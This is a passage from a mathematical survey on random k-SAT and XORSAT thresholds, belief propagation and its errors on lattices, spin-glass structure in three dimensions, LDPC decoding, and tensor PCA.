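If the right-hand side stays above some positive constant as n grows, a random formula at that density has a solution with probability at least that constant. Friedgut's theorem then implies that the probability is nearly 1 at every slightly lower density.

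E[Z²] is the expected number of pairs of solutions. Consider two assignments that agree on a fraction z of the variables. Each violates a random clause with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and both violate it with probability 2⁻ᵏzᵏ, since they must agree on all k of its variables. The expected number of such pairs that satisfy all rn clauses therefore grows at the rate

φ(z) = ln 2 + H(z) + r ln(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ + 2⁻ᵏzᵏ),

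where H(z) = −z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1 − z) comes from the number of ways to choose where the assignments agree. At z = 1/2 this rate is exactly twice the growth rate of E[Z], so the method needs φ to have its maximum there. H does, but the last term increases with z. The maximum therefore lies above 1/2 at every positive density, and E[Z²] is exponentially larger than (E[Z])². For k = 3 and r = 4 the maximum is at z ≈ 0.73, and the ratio E[Z²]/(E[Z])² grows like e^(0.059n). Applied to the plain number of solutions, the method gives no lower bound at all.

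Solutions agree too often because many variables appear more often with one sign than the other. If a variable appears nine times without negation and three times with it, most solutions set it to true, so two solutions are likely to agree on it. Formulas whose signs are more unbalanced than usual also have exponentially more solutions, so they dominate the average even though they are exponentially rare. Ding and colleagues point out that this happens even at densities where correlations within any given formula decay well.

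A separate problem arises close to the threshold, where φ has another peak just below z = 1. Pairs of solutions in the same cluster produce this peak, and the clusters responsible are so large that a typical formula contains none of them.

Dimitris Achlioptas and Cristopher Moore avoided the problem of leaning variables in 2002 by counting only solutions that remain solutions when every variable changes its value. For two such solutions, agreeing everywhere and disagreeing everywhere are equally favourable, so the growth rate is flat at z = 1/2. The restriction roughly halves the density the method can reach, giving a bound of 2ᵏ⁻¹ ln 2 minus a constant. Achlioptas and Yuval Peres reached 2ᵏ ln 2 − O(k) a year later. Amin Coja-Oghlan and Konstantinos Panagiotou then fixed how often each variable appears with each sign before counting, which raised the bound to 2ᵏ ln 2 − (3/2) ln 2, matching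 the predicted condensation density to this order.

### Counting clusters instead of solutions

Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou counted clusters of solutions to extend the lower bound beyond the condensation threshold. In *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold*, they proved a lower bound of 2ᵏ ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, up to an error that vanishes as k grows. An upper bound of the same form had been known since 1998. It was proved by counting only solutions in which no false variable can be changed to true without violating a clause. The two bounds still left a small gap at each fixed k.

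Ding and colleagues closed it for every k above some constant k₀, whose value they do not specify. They first had to prove that the 1RSB prediction defines a number, since physicists had obtained it from numerical solutions of the survey equations. Let u be the fraction of clusters in which a variable, with one of its clauses removed, is frozen at the value that does not satisfy that clause. The survey equations then become a recursion for the distribution of u, and the predicted growth rate of the number of clusters is

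C(r) = E[log(A + B − AB)] − (k − 1) r E[log(1 − u₁u₂…uₖ)],

where A and B are products of factors 1 − u₁u₂…uₖ₋₁, one factor for each of a Poisson number of clauses with mean kr/2. Ding and colleagues proved that the recursion converges when it starts from u = 1/2 everywhere, and that C then decreases with r and crosses zero exactly once in the relevant range. This zero is the predicted threshold. They could not extend the analysis of the recursion to all k ≥ 3.

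The proof that formulas above this density have no solutions uses interpolation, which Silvio Franz and Michele Leone had adapted from spin glasses to random formulas. Suppose each violated clause multiplies an assignment's weight by e^(−β) instead of ruling the assignment out, and let Z be the total weight. For any trial distribution of messages, interpolation gives an upper bound on the average of (1/n) log Z. Ding and colleagues used the distribution from the survey recursion and showed that, above the predicted threshold, this bound tends to minus infinity as β grows. A solution has weight 1 and would keep log Z at or above zero, so almost no formula has one. Because the trial distribution relies on the recursion, their upper bound on the threshold also covers only k ≥ k₀.

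Most of the paper concerns the lower bound. Two solutions belong to the same cluster if one can be turned into the other by changing one variable at a time, with every assignment along the way also a solution. Ding and colleagues applied the second-moment method to the number of clusters, which deals with the peak near z = 1. To deal with leaning variables, they also fixed how many variables have each possible neighbourhood out to a distance R. The earlier work fixed only the signs, which is not precise enough because a variable's lean also depends on its neighbours' leans, which depend on variables further away. Every R gives a lower bound, and the bounds approach the zero of C as R grows.

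Calculating the second moment then means maximising over a list of numbers that describes how pairs of clusters behave at each type of neighbourhood. The list grows without limit as R increases, and the problem is not convex. Ding and colleagues changed the numbers one block at a time. Each block corresponds to a tree inside the factor graph, and everything outside the tree stays fixed. On a single tree the problem is convex, and a recursion solves it. To make the recursion contract, they first removed some variables with unusual neighbourhoods, so that wide buffers of ordinary variables surround the unusual ones that remain. The fraction removed shrinks to zero as R increases, so the removal does not lower the bound in the limit.

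### Convergence for every k

The proof for small k came from studying the width of the transition, the number of clauses one must add to lower the probability of a solution from, say, 99% to 1%. Friedgut's work, with an appendix by Jean Bourgain, led only to a width of order n/log log n, and this bound stood for more than 25 years. The bound is weak because log log n grows very slowly, from about 2.6 for a million variables to 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown that a width of n/(log n)^(1+δ), for any δ > 0, would have major consequences for the conjecture that rₙ converges. Carenini (2026) reached n/log n, which is slightly weaker than this condition requires.

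A second report by Carenini reduced the width to order n^(1/2+1/k). Zakharov (2026) explains in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* that this bound is far stronger than Abbe and Montanari's criterion requires, and that it proves a limiting threshold exists for every k ≥ 3. In October 2026 an OpenAI model produced another proof, which does not use the criterion. Gamarnik rewrote it for human readers the following month.

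The proof adds random clauses one at a time to a formula on n variables. Let H be the largest number of clauses at which the formula still has a solution, and let λₙ be the median of H divided by n. The aim is to show that λₙ converges. A variable is frozen here if it has the same value in every solution of the formula, not just in every solution in one cluster. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable exactly when its k variables are all frozen at values that do not satisfy the clause. If f variables are frozen, this happens with probability (f/2n)ᵏ.

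Few variables are frozen on average. By symmetry, the expected fraction of frozen variables equals the probability that one particular variable x is frozen. Delete x from every clause that contains it, leaving k − 1 variables in each. If x was frozen, the shortened formula has no solution, since any solution would satisfy the original formula with x set to either value. The other clauses are satisfiable on their own, so the few shortened clauses make the formula unsatisfiable.

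With p = f/2n, a short clause destroys the formula with probability pᵏ⁻¹, and a full-length clause does so with probability pᵏ. About 2n^(1/k) full-length clauses are therefore at least as likely to destroy the formula as one short clause, apart from a small error when p is tiny. So the probability that x is frozen after m clauses is at most roughly the drop in the probability of a solution over the next few multiples of n^(1/k) clauses. The probability of a solution can fall by at most 1 in total, so the sum of these drops over all m is of order n^(1/k). The expected number of frozen variables, averaged over the whole process, is therefore also of order n^(1/k). For a million variables and k = 3, this is 100 times a constant.

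H is therefore concentrated around its mean. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of H by a sum over clauses, where each term is the expected squared change in H when one clause is left out. With so few frozen variables, a single clause rarely determines when the last solution disappears. Each term is at most of order n^(2/k), so the standard deviation of H is at most of order n^(1/2+1/k), the same exponent as Carenini's width. This is small compared with n for k ≥ 3, but for k = 2 it would be of order n and the argument would fail.

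Now split the n variables into groups of n₁ and n₂, and replace the clauses one by one with clauses whose variables all come from the same group. If the groups contain f₁ and f₂ frozen variables, convexity of xᵏ gives

(n₁/n)(f₁/2n₁)ᵏ + (n₂/n)(f₂/2n₂)ᵏ ≥ ((f₁ + f₂)/2n)ᵏ.

The left-hand side is the probability that a confined clause destroys the formula, and the right-hand side is the same probability for an ordinary clause. Each replacement can thus only make a solution less likely. With a Poisson number of clauses, the full formula is at least as likely to have a solution as the two separate formulas are to both have one. At the smaller of the densities λₙ₁ and λₙ₂, this probability is at least 1/(2e)², or about 3%. Because H is concentrated, a 3% chance of a solution at some density means that the median cannot lie far below it. Hence

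λₙ ≥ min(λₙ₁, λₙ₂) − 5n^(−δ), with δ = (k − 2)/(4k).

This property is called near-superadditivity. The last step is to build any large n out of blocks of s or s + 1 variables, merging them in pairs. The errors shrink geometrically as the blocks get larger, so their total is at most a constant times s^(−δ). So for every n ≥ s², λₙ is at least λₛ minus a small amount. The sequence λₙ converges because it is bounded and can never fall far below its earlier values.

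The argument does not compute the limit. In principle, the final inequality turns the median at one size into a lower bound for all much larger sizes. But with Gamarnik's constants and k = 3, the allowance for error drops below one clause per variable only when s exceeds about 3 × 10³¹. The proof does not use clusters or surveys, so it provides no evidence for the 1RSB value. Sharpness also follows from the proof without Friedgut's theorem, although that theorem applies to many problems besides k-SAT.

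In November 2026 Zakharov extended the method to NAE-k-SAT, in which every clause must contain both a true and a false literal, and to colouring the vertices of a random hypergraph with two colours so that every edge contains both. Flipping every value in a solution of either problem gives another solution, so no variable is frozen. Zakharov instead groups variables whose values relative to each other are the same in every solution. It is still not known, for general q, whether a limiting threshold exists for colouring ordinary random graphs with q colours. Gamarnik expects the approach to work for that problem, but not for splitting a sparse random graph into equal halves with as few edges as possible between them, because the convexity inequality fails there.

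### The value for 3-SAT

By 2008 the upper bound for 3-SAT had fallen from the first-moment value of 5.19 to 4.4898. In October 2026 Vorobyev proved in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that formulas at density 4.268 almost never have a solution. Language models drove the research, and the proof is formalised in the proof assistant Lean.

Vorobyev's argument also uses interpolation, but it tracks the minimum number of clauses an assignment can violate. It replaces each clause with constraints on single variables. Each constraint keeps one literal of a clause and replaces each of the other two with a coin toss that comes up "false" with probability u. If both are "false", the remaining literal must be true. The inequality b³ − 3bc² + 2c³ = (b − c)²(b + 2c) ≥ 0, for non-negative b and c, ensures that the comparison always errs in the same direction.

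The resulting test evaluates the same expression C(r) for any chosen distribution of u. If C(r) is negative, formulas at density r almost never have a solution. The distribution need not solve the survey equations, and a crude one is good enough. Vorobyev lets u be 0.05, 0.4 or 0.85, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At r = 4.268, the first term of C is then at most −0.7611928 and the second at most 0.7611816, so their sum is at most −0.0000112.

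The cavity prediction of 4.26675 is 0.00125 below this bound. There has been much less progress on the lower bound, where the best result, from analyses of algorithms, has been 3.52 since the early 2000s. Together with Carenini's theorem, these bounds show that 3-SAT has a limiting threshold between 3.52 and 4.268. They don't rule out the value of at most 4.262 that Lundow and Markström inferred from simulations. Proving that the threshold is 4.267 would require a matching lower bound, and the estimates that Ding and colleagues used for their lower bound rely on large k.

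For each density, the smallest possible fraction of violated clauses has a limit. Gamarnik asks whether d*, the density above which this limit is positive, equals the satisfiability threshold. It can't be lower, but it might be higher, in which case formulas at densities between the two would have no solution, yet some assignment would violate only a vanishing fraction of the clauses. Gamarnik considers it extremely plausible that the two densities coincide, and notes that a much stronger concentration bound for H would prove it.

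For large k (k ≥ k₀), the interpolation bound implies that the two densities are equal. The sum Z includes the best assignment, so log Z is at least −β times the smallest number of violated clauses. Above the threshold, Ding and colleagues' bound on the average of (1/n) log Z becomes negative at some finite β, so this number grows in proportion to n. For k = 3, Vorobyev's proof gives linear growth at density 4.268, so d* is also at most 4.268.

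### Where belief propagation fails on k-SAT

The cavity method predicts more about random k-SAT than the threshold. For example, BP estimates the number of solutions, Z. For 2-SAT, its estimate of (1/n) log Z is correct at every density below the threshold. For large k, Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana (2020), in *Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model*, proved two theorems about the version in which each violated clause multiplies an assignment's weight by e^(−β). In both theorems, BP starts from messages that give true and false equal probability.

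Their positive result assumes that the values of two randomly chosen variables become independent as n grows, which is a weak form of replica symmetry. Under this assumption, the Bethe estimate of (1/n) log Z is correct in the limit for every β ≥ 1 and every density up to 2ᵏ ln 2 − 10k. However, mathematicians have verified the assumption only when the average variable appears in at most about log k clauses, whereas near the threshold it appears in about k2ᵏ ln 2.

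The other theorem is unconditional. When β is large and the density lies between about 2ᵏ ln 2 − (3/2) ln 2 and the satisfiability threshold, pairs of variables remain correlated and BP overestimates log Z by an amount proportional to n, however many iterations it runs. This range starts at the predicted condensation density, where physicists expected BP to begin failing. To prove the theorem, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues calculated the value log Z would have under replica symmetry and found that it exceeds the upper bound from interpolation. Neither theorem covers the densities between 2ᵏ ln 2 − 10k and condensation, where the cavity method predicts that BP is still correct.

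### One-step replica symmetry breaking in regular NAE-SAT

These results show that replica symmetry fails above condensation, but they do not show that the 1RSB description is correct there. The strongest confirmation of that description is for NAE-SAT on a regular factor graph, where every variable appears in exactly d clauses. Because of this regularity and the symmetry between true and false, variables are not biased toward either value, which removes one obstacle to the second-moment method.

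Allan Sly, Nike Sun and Yumeng Zhang proved that, for large k and clause densities r up to the condensation density, the growth rate of the number of solutions equals the replica symmetric value log 2 + r log(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). Above the condensation density, the rate is strictly lower and equals the 1RSB value. Condensation occurs at about (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1) ln 2 clauses per variable, and the last solutions disappear about 0.097 clauses per variable above that.

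Nam, Sly and Sohn (2020), in *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT I*, described the solutions between these two densities. A bounded number of clusters contains nearly all of them, however large n is. With probability tending to 1 as n grows, the absolute value of the overlap between two random solutions is close to either 0 or a fixed number p* between 0 and 1. It is near p* when the solutions come from the same cluster or from two clusters that are mirror images of each other. The clusters therefore have no further levels of structure, in contrast to the SK model, where overlaps take a continuous range of values.

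At first they could prove this only for a positive fraction of instances. Short cycles in the factor graph multiply the number of clusters by a random factor, which keeps the second moment too large. In *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT II*, Nam, Sly and Sohn (2021) divided out the effect of the short cycles and showed that the remaining count is concentrated, which extends the result to almost all instances. The short cycles change the number of clusters by a constant factor, which does not affect the free energy density.

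The 1RSB cavity calculation assumes that the relative sizes of the largest clusters follow a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. Nam and colleagues confirmed that these clusters have comparable sizes, but left open whether their relative sizes follow this distribution.

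## Errors from short loops in lattice models

A large random graph has too few short cycles to change the free energy density. In the square lattice, where each spin interacts with its four nearest neighbours, every spin lies on four cycles of length four. This number stays the same as the lattice grows, so BP's error per spin does not shrink to zero.

### The square-lattice Ising model

Take Ising spins on the square lattice with coupling b = 1/T and no external field. A spin that sends a message to one neighbour has received messages from the other three. If all messages equal h, the BP equation is

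h′ = 3 atanh(tanh(b) tanh(h)). (independence presumed)

For small h this is close to 3 tanh(b) h, so a small bias dies out if 3 tanh(b) is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. BP therefore predicts that magnetisation begins at tanh(b) = 1/3, or b = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347, which is a temperature of 2.885. Lars Onsager's exact solution gives b = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.441, a temperature of 2.269, so BP overestimates the transition temperature by 27%.

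Between these two temperatures, BP wrongly predicts that the lattice is magnetized. At b = 0.4, any slight bias in the starting messages grows until h is about 0.71, which gives an average spin of 0.74 in the direction of the bias. The true average is zero. BP's free energy density is still close to the exact value, at 0.866 compared with 0.879.

The messages converge, small disturbances die out, and the entropy is a plausible 0.34 per spin, so the solution shows no internal sign of the error. The replica symmetric solution of the SK model, by contrast, could be recognised as wrong from its negative entropy. No check on the messages alone could detect the error here, because a random graph in which every vertex has four neighbours leads to exactly the same equations, and 0.866 is the correct answer on that graph by Dembo and Montanari's theorem.

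Zhou and Zheng (2015), in *Loop-corrected belief propagation for lattice spin models*, explain why BP magnetises too early. Let m, h, i and n be the corners of a square, in order. The message from n to m should describe n with m removed. But BP computes it from i's message to n, which depends on h's message to i, which depends on m's message to h. Part of m's bias therefore returns to m around the square, and BP treats it as independent evidence.

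### Treating small clusters exactly

In 1951 Ryoichi Kikuchi proposed an approximation that treats small groups of spins exactly. Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss later turned it into a message-passing algorithm, generalised BP, and Kikuchi's clusters have also found a use in tensor PCA, the problem of finding a signal in a noisy array. With squares as the largest groups, the estimate is

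log Z ≈ Σ log z(square) − Σ log z(edge) + Σ log z(spin),

where each z is the partition function of a small region, given the messages that reach it from outside. The signs make everything count once. An edge lies in two squares, and 2 − 1 = 1. A spin lies in four squares and four edges, and 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

Ordinary BP passes on only the lean of single spins. Generalised BP also sends a message from each square to each of its edges, which says how strongly the rest of the square ties the edge's two spins together. Domínguez, Mulet and colleagues (2016), in *Gauge-free cluster variational method by maximal messages and moment matching*, show that without magnetisation this extra coupling U solves

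U = atanh(tanh³(b + U)).

The cube comes from the other three edges of the square, which form a chain between the two spins. Each of these edges has coupling b + U instead of b because the square on its far side also strengthens it.

At b = 0.4 the solution is U ≈ 0.098, and each edge receives this amount from each of its two squares. The correlation between neighbouring spins is then tanh(0.4 + 2U) ≈ 0.534, close to the exact 0.553. BP gives 0.657 with its false magnetisation and 0.380 with uniform messages. The critical point moves to b = ½ ln((5 + √17)/4) ≈ 0.412, a temperature of 2.43, which reduces the error in the critical temperature from 27% to 7%.

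Larger clusters give more accurate estimates. Squares of 4 × 4 spins give b ≈ 0.429, an error of about 3% in the temperature. *Cluster Variation Method in Statistical Physics and Probabilistic Graphical Models* extrapolates from increasingly large clusters to 0.4397, within 0.3% of the exact value. But the memory needed for one message grows like 2^(L²/2) for squares of side L, and Zhou and Zheng consider sides of 6 or more impractical.

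Their own method keeps the independence assumption and removes the false feedback instead. Each message accounts for two deleted spins instead of one, which raises the estimated critical point from 0.347 to 0.372. Three deleted spins raise it to 0.390, but the algorithm must distinguish 29 arrangements. Applied to blocks of 8 × 8 spins, with two deleted blocks, the method matches generalised BP on 4 × 4 squares.

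The error also shrinks as the dimension of the lattice rises. When each spin has more neighbours, the transition occurs at a weaker coupling, so less influence travels round each square. The table gives the error in the critical temperature, calculated from the values that Domínguez and colleagues list. The last column is for Montanari and Tommaso Rizzo's correction, which accounts for the correlations that loops create between a removed spin's neighbours.

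| Dimension | BP | Kikuchi squares | Montanari–Rizzo correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | +27% | +7% | diverges |
| 3 | +9.3% | +2.2% | −7.1% |
| 4 | +4.0% | +1.1% | −1.3% |
| 5 | +2.1% | +0.5% | −0.4% |

### Adding loops one at a time

The loop series corrects BP by adding a term for each subgraph without loose ends. Around uniform messages, a single square contributes tanh⁴(b) relative to the Bethe estimate, much as the full ring contributed tanhⁿ(b) in the ring of spins. On a large lattice, one can't stop after the short loops, because two separate squares also form a subgraph without loose ends, and a lattice of n spins has about n²/2 such pairs, n³/6 triples, and so on.

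Midha and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Belief Propagation*, avoid this by expanding log Z instead of Z. Separate loops then drop out, and only connected groups of loops remain, whose number is proportional to n. With t = tanh(b), the expansion around uniform messages begins

(1/n) log Z = log 2 + 2 log cosh(b) + t⁴ + 2t⁶ + (9/2)t⁸ + 12t¹⁰ + …

The terms before t⁴ are the BP estimate, t⁴ comes from the squares, and 2t⁶ comes from the two orientations of a 1 × 2 rectangle. At b = 0.4 the successive estimates are 0.849, 0.870, 0.876, 0.878 and 0.879, and the last is within 0.001 of the exact value. The uniform messages give a worse first estimate than the magnetised ones, and BP moves away from them at this coupling, but they have the right symmetry and the loop terms correct the estimate.

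Midha and Zhang prove that the error falls exponentially with the size of the largest group included, provided that each loop's contribution decays fast enough with its length. The required rate grows with the logarithm of the number of neighbours, since the decay must outpace the growth in the number of loops. The running time is proportional to n but exponential in the size of the groups. At Onsager's critical point, where BP is least accurate, the terms of the series above no longer shrink exponentially, so the correction takes the most computation there.

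### Random couplings and a false transition

BP can also predict a spin glass that does not exist. When each edge of the square lattice has a random coupling of b or −b, the transition depends on the squared disturbance, which grows by a factor of 3 tanh²(b) per step. The cavity calculation therefore puts a spin-glass transition at b ≈ 0.66, but Zhou and Zheng cite strong numerical evidence that there is no such transition at any positive temperature. On a given large lattice, uniform messages already become unstable at b ≈ 0.37, and BP does not converge above 0.66. *Beyond the Mean Field Approximation for Spin Glasses* finds that the same approximation allows a spin glass in any dimension above 1, whereas numerical work indicates that the limit is 2.

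In three dimensions, simulations show a transition in the standard Edwards–Anderson model, where neighbouring spins on a cubic lattice have independent random couplings. For Gaussian couplings of variance 1, the transition is at a temperature of about 0.95. Pei (2026) points out in *Positive-temperature spin-glass order on the three-dimensional Migdal–Kadanoff lattice* that nobody has proved this transition exists. Pei proves order on a substitute lattice, built by repeatedly replacing each edge with four parallel branches of two edges. The effective couplings on that lattice obey an exact recursion with the same atanh(tanh · tanh) terms as the BP equation.

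### The dispute over the three-dimensional spin glass

Physicists have disagreed for four decades about the structure of the Edwards–Anderson model below its transition. Some expect replica symmetry breaking (RSB), with many states as in the SK model. Others favor the droplet picture, which has only two states, related by flipping every spin. In that picture, flipping a large region raises the energy by an amount that grows as a power of the region's size, so two configurations drawn from the same instance almost always have overlap q or −q.

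*On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (Chilin, Marinari and colleagues, 2026) describes these two pictures and two hybrids. The four differ in how much energy it takes to flip a large share of the spins, and in whether the boundary of the flipped region crosses a fixed fraction of the edges as the lattice grows.

| Picture | Cost of a large flip | Fraction of edges on the boundary |
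|---|---|---|
| RSB | stays bounded | stays positive |
| Trivial–nontrivial (TNT) | stays bounded | shrinks to zero |
| Chaotic pairs | grows | stays positive |
| Droplet | grows | shrinks to zero |

Results from simulations of three-dimensional lattices support a bounded excitation energy. Pairs of configurations with overlap near zero consistently appear, and their probability does not fall noticeably as the lattice grows. Chilin, Parisi and colleagues measured the boundaries between such pairs on lattices of up to 18³ spins, at about a fifth of the transition temperature. The boundary crosses 26% of the edges at side 8 and 21% at side 16, and their best fit levels off, as RSB predicts, at about 10%. A pure power law that falls to zero does not fit, but when they allow a correction to the power law, its exponent is 0.02 ± 0.63, which excludes very little. Bernaschi (2026), in *Low energy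 excitations in a long prism geometry*, also finds a correlation-length exponent that agrees with RSB.

Supporters of the droplet picture reply that these lattices are too small. *Nature of spin glass order in physical dimensions* (Vedula, Moore and Sharma, 2024) studied a chain of spins with long-range couplings, which serves as a proxy for a lattice of adjustable dimension and allows much larger sizes. In a version that corresponds to between three and four dimensions, features of RSB appeared in short chains and vanished above roughly 4,000 to 8,000 spins. A cubic lattice with that many spins has sides of 16 to 20, about the largest size in the new simulations, but it is a guess that the crossover occurs at the same number of spins in both models.

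Vedula and colleagues also point to temperature chaos, the reorganisation of the spins over long distances after a small change in temperature. The exponent that governs this distance is about 1.04 in simulations. The droplet picture, using separately measured exponents, gives 1.06, and RSB values would give 1.5.

Applying an external field should distinguish RSB from the droplet picture more clearly, because only RSB allows a transition in a field. But the evidence conflicts. Vedula and colleagues cite their own simulations, in which the transition disappears below six dimensions, while *Evidence of de Almeida-Thouless line below six dimensions* (2025) reports that it persists.

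Rigorous results have ruled out some possibilities but have not settled which theory is correct. The critical droplet of a coupling is the set of spins that flip when that coupling is changed until the ground state changes. *Critical Droplets and Replica Symmetry Breaking* (Newman and Stein, 2024) showed that the low-energy boundaries RSB predicts between ground states exist only if the boundaries of some critical droplets contain a positive fraction of all edges. Newman and Stein have since ruled out such droplets in every dimension. *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses* (Newman and Stein, November 2026) excluded the remaining way in which one coupling could affect the stability of the whole ground state. Together these results seem to count against RSB at zero temperature, but Newman and Stein still regard the number of ground states as an open question.

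Even if there is only one pair of ground states, that might not settle what happens at positive temperature. Wang (2026), in *Chaos picture of spin glasses*, argues that many states can coexist there even though large flips typically take a lot of energy, because temperature chaos keeps changing which state dominates, and two states sometimes have similar weight during a change. This would reconcile much of the evidence for RSB with the evidence for the droplet picture, but the argument is heuristic. RSB describes the three-dimensional model better than the droplet picture does at the sizes that simulations can reach, but whether it still would on much larger lattices is unresolved.

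### Decoding with few short loops

Gallager's low-density parity-check codes use BP on graphs that have few short loops. In one family, each of n bits belongs to three parity checks, and each check requires its six bits to have an even sum. There are n/2 checks, so about half of the bits carry data. Suppose the channel erases each bit with probability ε. A check with just one missing bit restores it, and BP amounts to repeating this step. Let x be the probability that a bit is still missing when one of its checks is left out. Each of its other two checks can restore the bit only if the five remaining bits in that check are known, so

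x′ = ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)². (independence presumed)

Starting from x = ε, the recursion drives x to zero if ε is below about 0.429. Long random codes behave as the recursion predicts, because their graphs are locally tree-like. No code in which half the bits carry data can work reliably above ε = 0.5, so BP comes fairly close to the limit.

The recursion gives little information about very rare failures. Suppose three bits a, b and c share one check, and each pair of them shares another. If the channel erases all three, every check that could help has at least two missing bits, and BP stops. The checks still determine the bits, since combining the check on all three with the check on a and b gives c. This failure has probability ε³ however long the code is. At ε = 0.1 that is one in a thousand, while the recursion predicts complete success.

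Such groups are rare in long random codes and barely change the average fraction of missing bits, but one is enough to stop the failure rate from falling steeply as the channel improves. Engineers call this levelling-off an error floor, and it matters in applications that can tolerate only one failure in a billion.

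## Random XORSAT, tensor PCA and wrong inferences about hardness

Researchers also use the cavity method to predict that a problem has no fast algorithm. *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018) describes how this works for problems with a signal hidden in noise. BP always has an uninformative fixed point, at which the messages contain no information about the signal. If small departures from that point die out, BP never finds the signal, and researchers expect every other efficient algorithm to fail too. By a related rule, they consider a problem hard once its solutions split into separate clusters.

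Both rules go from the behaviour of one method to a claim about all algorithms. That inference can fail even when the cavity estimates are exact, as they are for random XORSAT.

### The threshold of random 3-XORSAT

An instance of random 3-XORSAT has n variables with values 0 or 1 and m = rn equations of the form

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = b (mod 2).

Each equation has three randomly chosen variables, and b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A fixed assignment satisfies each equation with probability 1/2, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, and almost no instance has a solution above r = 1. The second-moment method proves that solutions exist up to r = 0.889. The threshold lies between these values, and a simple reduction finds it.

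If a variable appears in only one equation, we can always set it to satisfy that equation, so deleting both does not affect whether the system has a solution. This may leave other variables in only one equation, so we repeat the deletion until every remaining variable appears in at least two. The remaining system is the 2-core.

A cavity argument gives its size. Take a variable in some equation, ignore that equation, and let Q be the probability that at least one of the variable's other equations survives. Another equation survives if its two other variables have support of the same kind, which has probability Q². The number of other equations is Poisson with mean 3r, so

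Q = 1 − exp(−3rQ²). (independence presumed)

Below r = 0.818 the only solution is Q = 0, and the deletions remove the whole system. Above it, let Q be the largest solution and let λ = 3rQ². The core then contains a fraction 1 − (1 + λ)exp(−λ) of the variables and rQ³n equations. The core appears suddenly at r = 0.818, with 36% of the variables and 0.84 equations per core variable. This ratio increases with r and reaches 1 at r = 0.918, where λ is 2.149 and the core contains 63% of the variables.

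The core's satisfiability threshold is exactly one equation per variable. At r = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the full system has 2⁵⁰ solutions on average, but its core has about 673 variables and 695 equations, so the probability of any solution is at most about one in seven million. As in k-SAT, rare systems with very many solutions account for the large average.

Olivier Dubois and Jacques Mandler proved the threshold for three variables per equation, and Pittel and Sorkin (2012) extended the proof to any larger number k in *The Satisfiability Threshold for k-XORSAT*. Their proof counts sets of equations in which every variable appears an even number of times, so that the left-hand sides add to zero. If no such set exists, the system has a solution whatever the right-hand sides are. In a core with fewer equations than variables, the expected number of such sets tends to zero.

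Mézard, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zecchina, in *Alternative solutions to diluted p-spin models and XORSAT problems*, had obtained the same number, 0.917935, from a 1RSB cavity calculation. The replica symmetric calculation gives 1.295, which exceeds the upper bound of 1. Plain BP does better at counting solutions. Uniform messages are a fixed point with a Bethe estimate of 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, which is the exact number of solutions for almost every instance below the threshold.

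### Clusters and Gaussian elimination

Between r = 0.818 and r = 0.918 the solutions form clusters, as they do in k-SAT. Flipping one variable in a solution of the core violates at least two equations. Repairing each of them means flipping another variable, which violates further equations, and typically a fixed fraction of the variables must flip before every equation holds again. In *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae*, Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues (2011) proved that 0.818 is the exact clustering threshold and that the number of clusters is, to leading order, 2ᵏ, where k is the number of core variables minus the number of core equations. Just above the threshold, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 2⁵⁸ clusters, and about 72% of the variables are frozen within each one.

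Local algorithms do badly in this range. *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* reports that exponentially many metastable states keep even the best local searches from converging quickly. In *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem*, Yung (2024) studied algorithms that visit the variables in random order and set each one after looking only a fixed distance into the factor graph. Yung proved that for k ≥ 13 these algorithms almost never find a solution above the clustering threshold, even if they compute exact marginals on trees, as BP and survey propagation do. Yung expects the same for every k ≥ 3 but has not proved it.

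Yet Gaussian elimination solves every instance, whether or not the solutions form clusters. It uses one equation to express a variable in terms of others, substitutes the result into the remaining equations and repeats. This takes at most about n³ steps and also gives the exact number of solutions.

Message passing fails here because the relevant information is spread over a large part of the system. In a tree-like neighbourhood, each variable is 0 in half of the local solutions and 1 in the other half, whatever the right-hand sides are, so the neighbourhood gives BP no information favouring either value. A contradiction requires a set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel and whose right-hand sides add up to 1. A small set is almost always tree-like and has a variable that appears only once, so its left-hand sides can't cancel. The sets that do cancel contain a fixed fraction of all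 the equations. Elimination finds them by adding equations together, which produces equations with more and more variables. These follow from the original equations but are not in the factor graph that BP runs on.

Elimination still takes longer above the clustering threshold. According to *Tensor networks for p-spin models* (2024), always eliminating the variable that appears in the fewest remaining equations takes time proportional to n below the threshold and n³ above it. Ibrahimi and colleagues found that below the same threshold, one can generate all solutions from a single one using changes that each affect at most a power of log n variables. Above it, such changes generate only the solutions within one cluster. Nobody knows a linear-time algorithm for the clustered range, so clustering may be a barrier to linear-time algorithms, though not to polynomial-time ones.

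### Tensor PCA

XORSAT is easy because of exact algebra, but message passing can also fall short on problems full of noise. In tensor PCA, the unknown is a vector x of n random signs. For every group of p coordinates one observes the product of their signs, multiplied by a signal strength L, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. For p = 3 the data are

Yᵢⱼₖ = L xᵢxⱼxₖ + noise,

and the task is to recover x. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, compare the signal strengths that different methods need. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its last two columns are for n = 10,000.

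| Method | Signal needed | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exhaustive search | n^((1−p)/2) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Sum-of-squares and the best spectral methods | n^(−p/4) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| AMP, gradient descent and other local methods | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For matrices (p = 2) all three rows agree, and AMP achieves the best possible accuracy.

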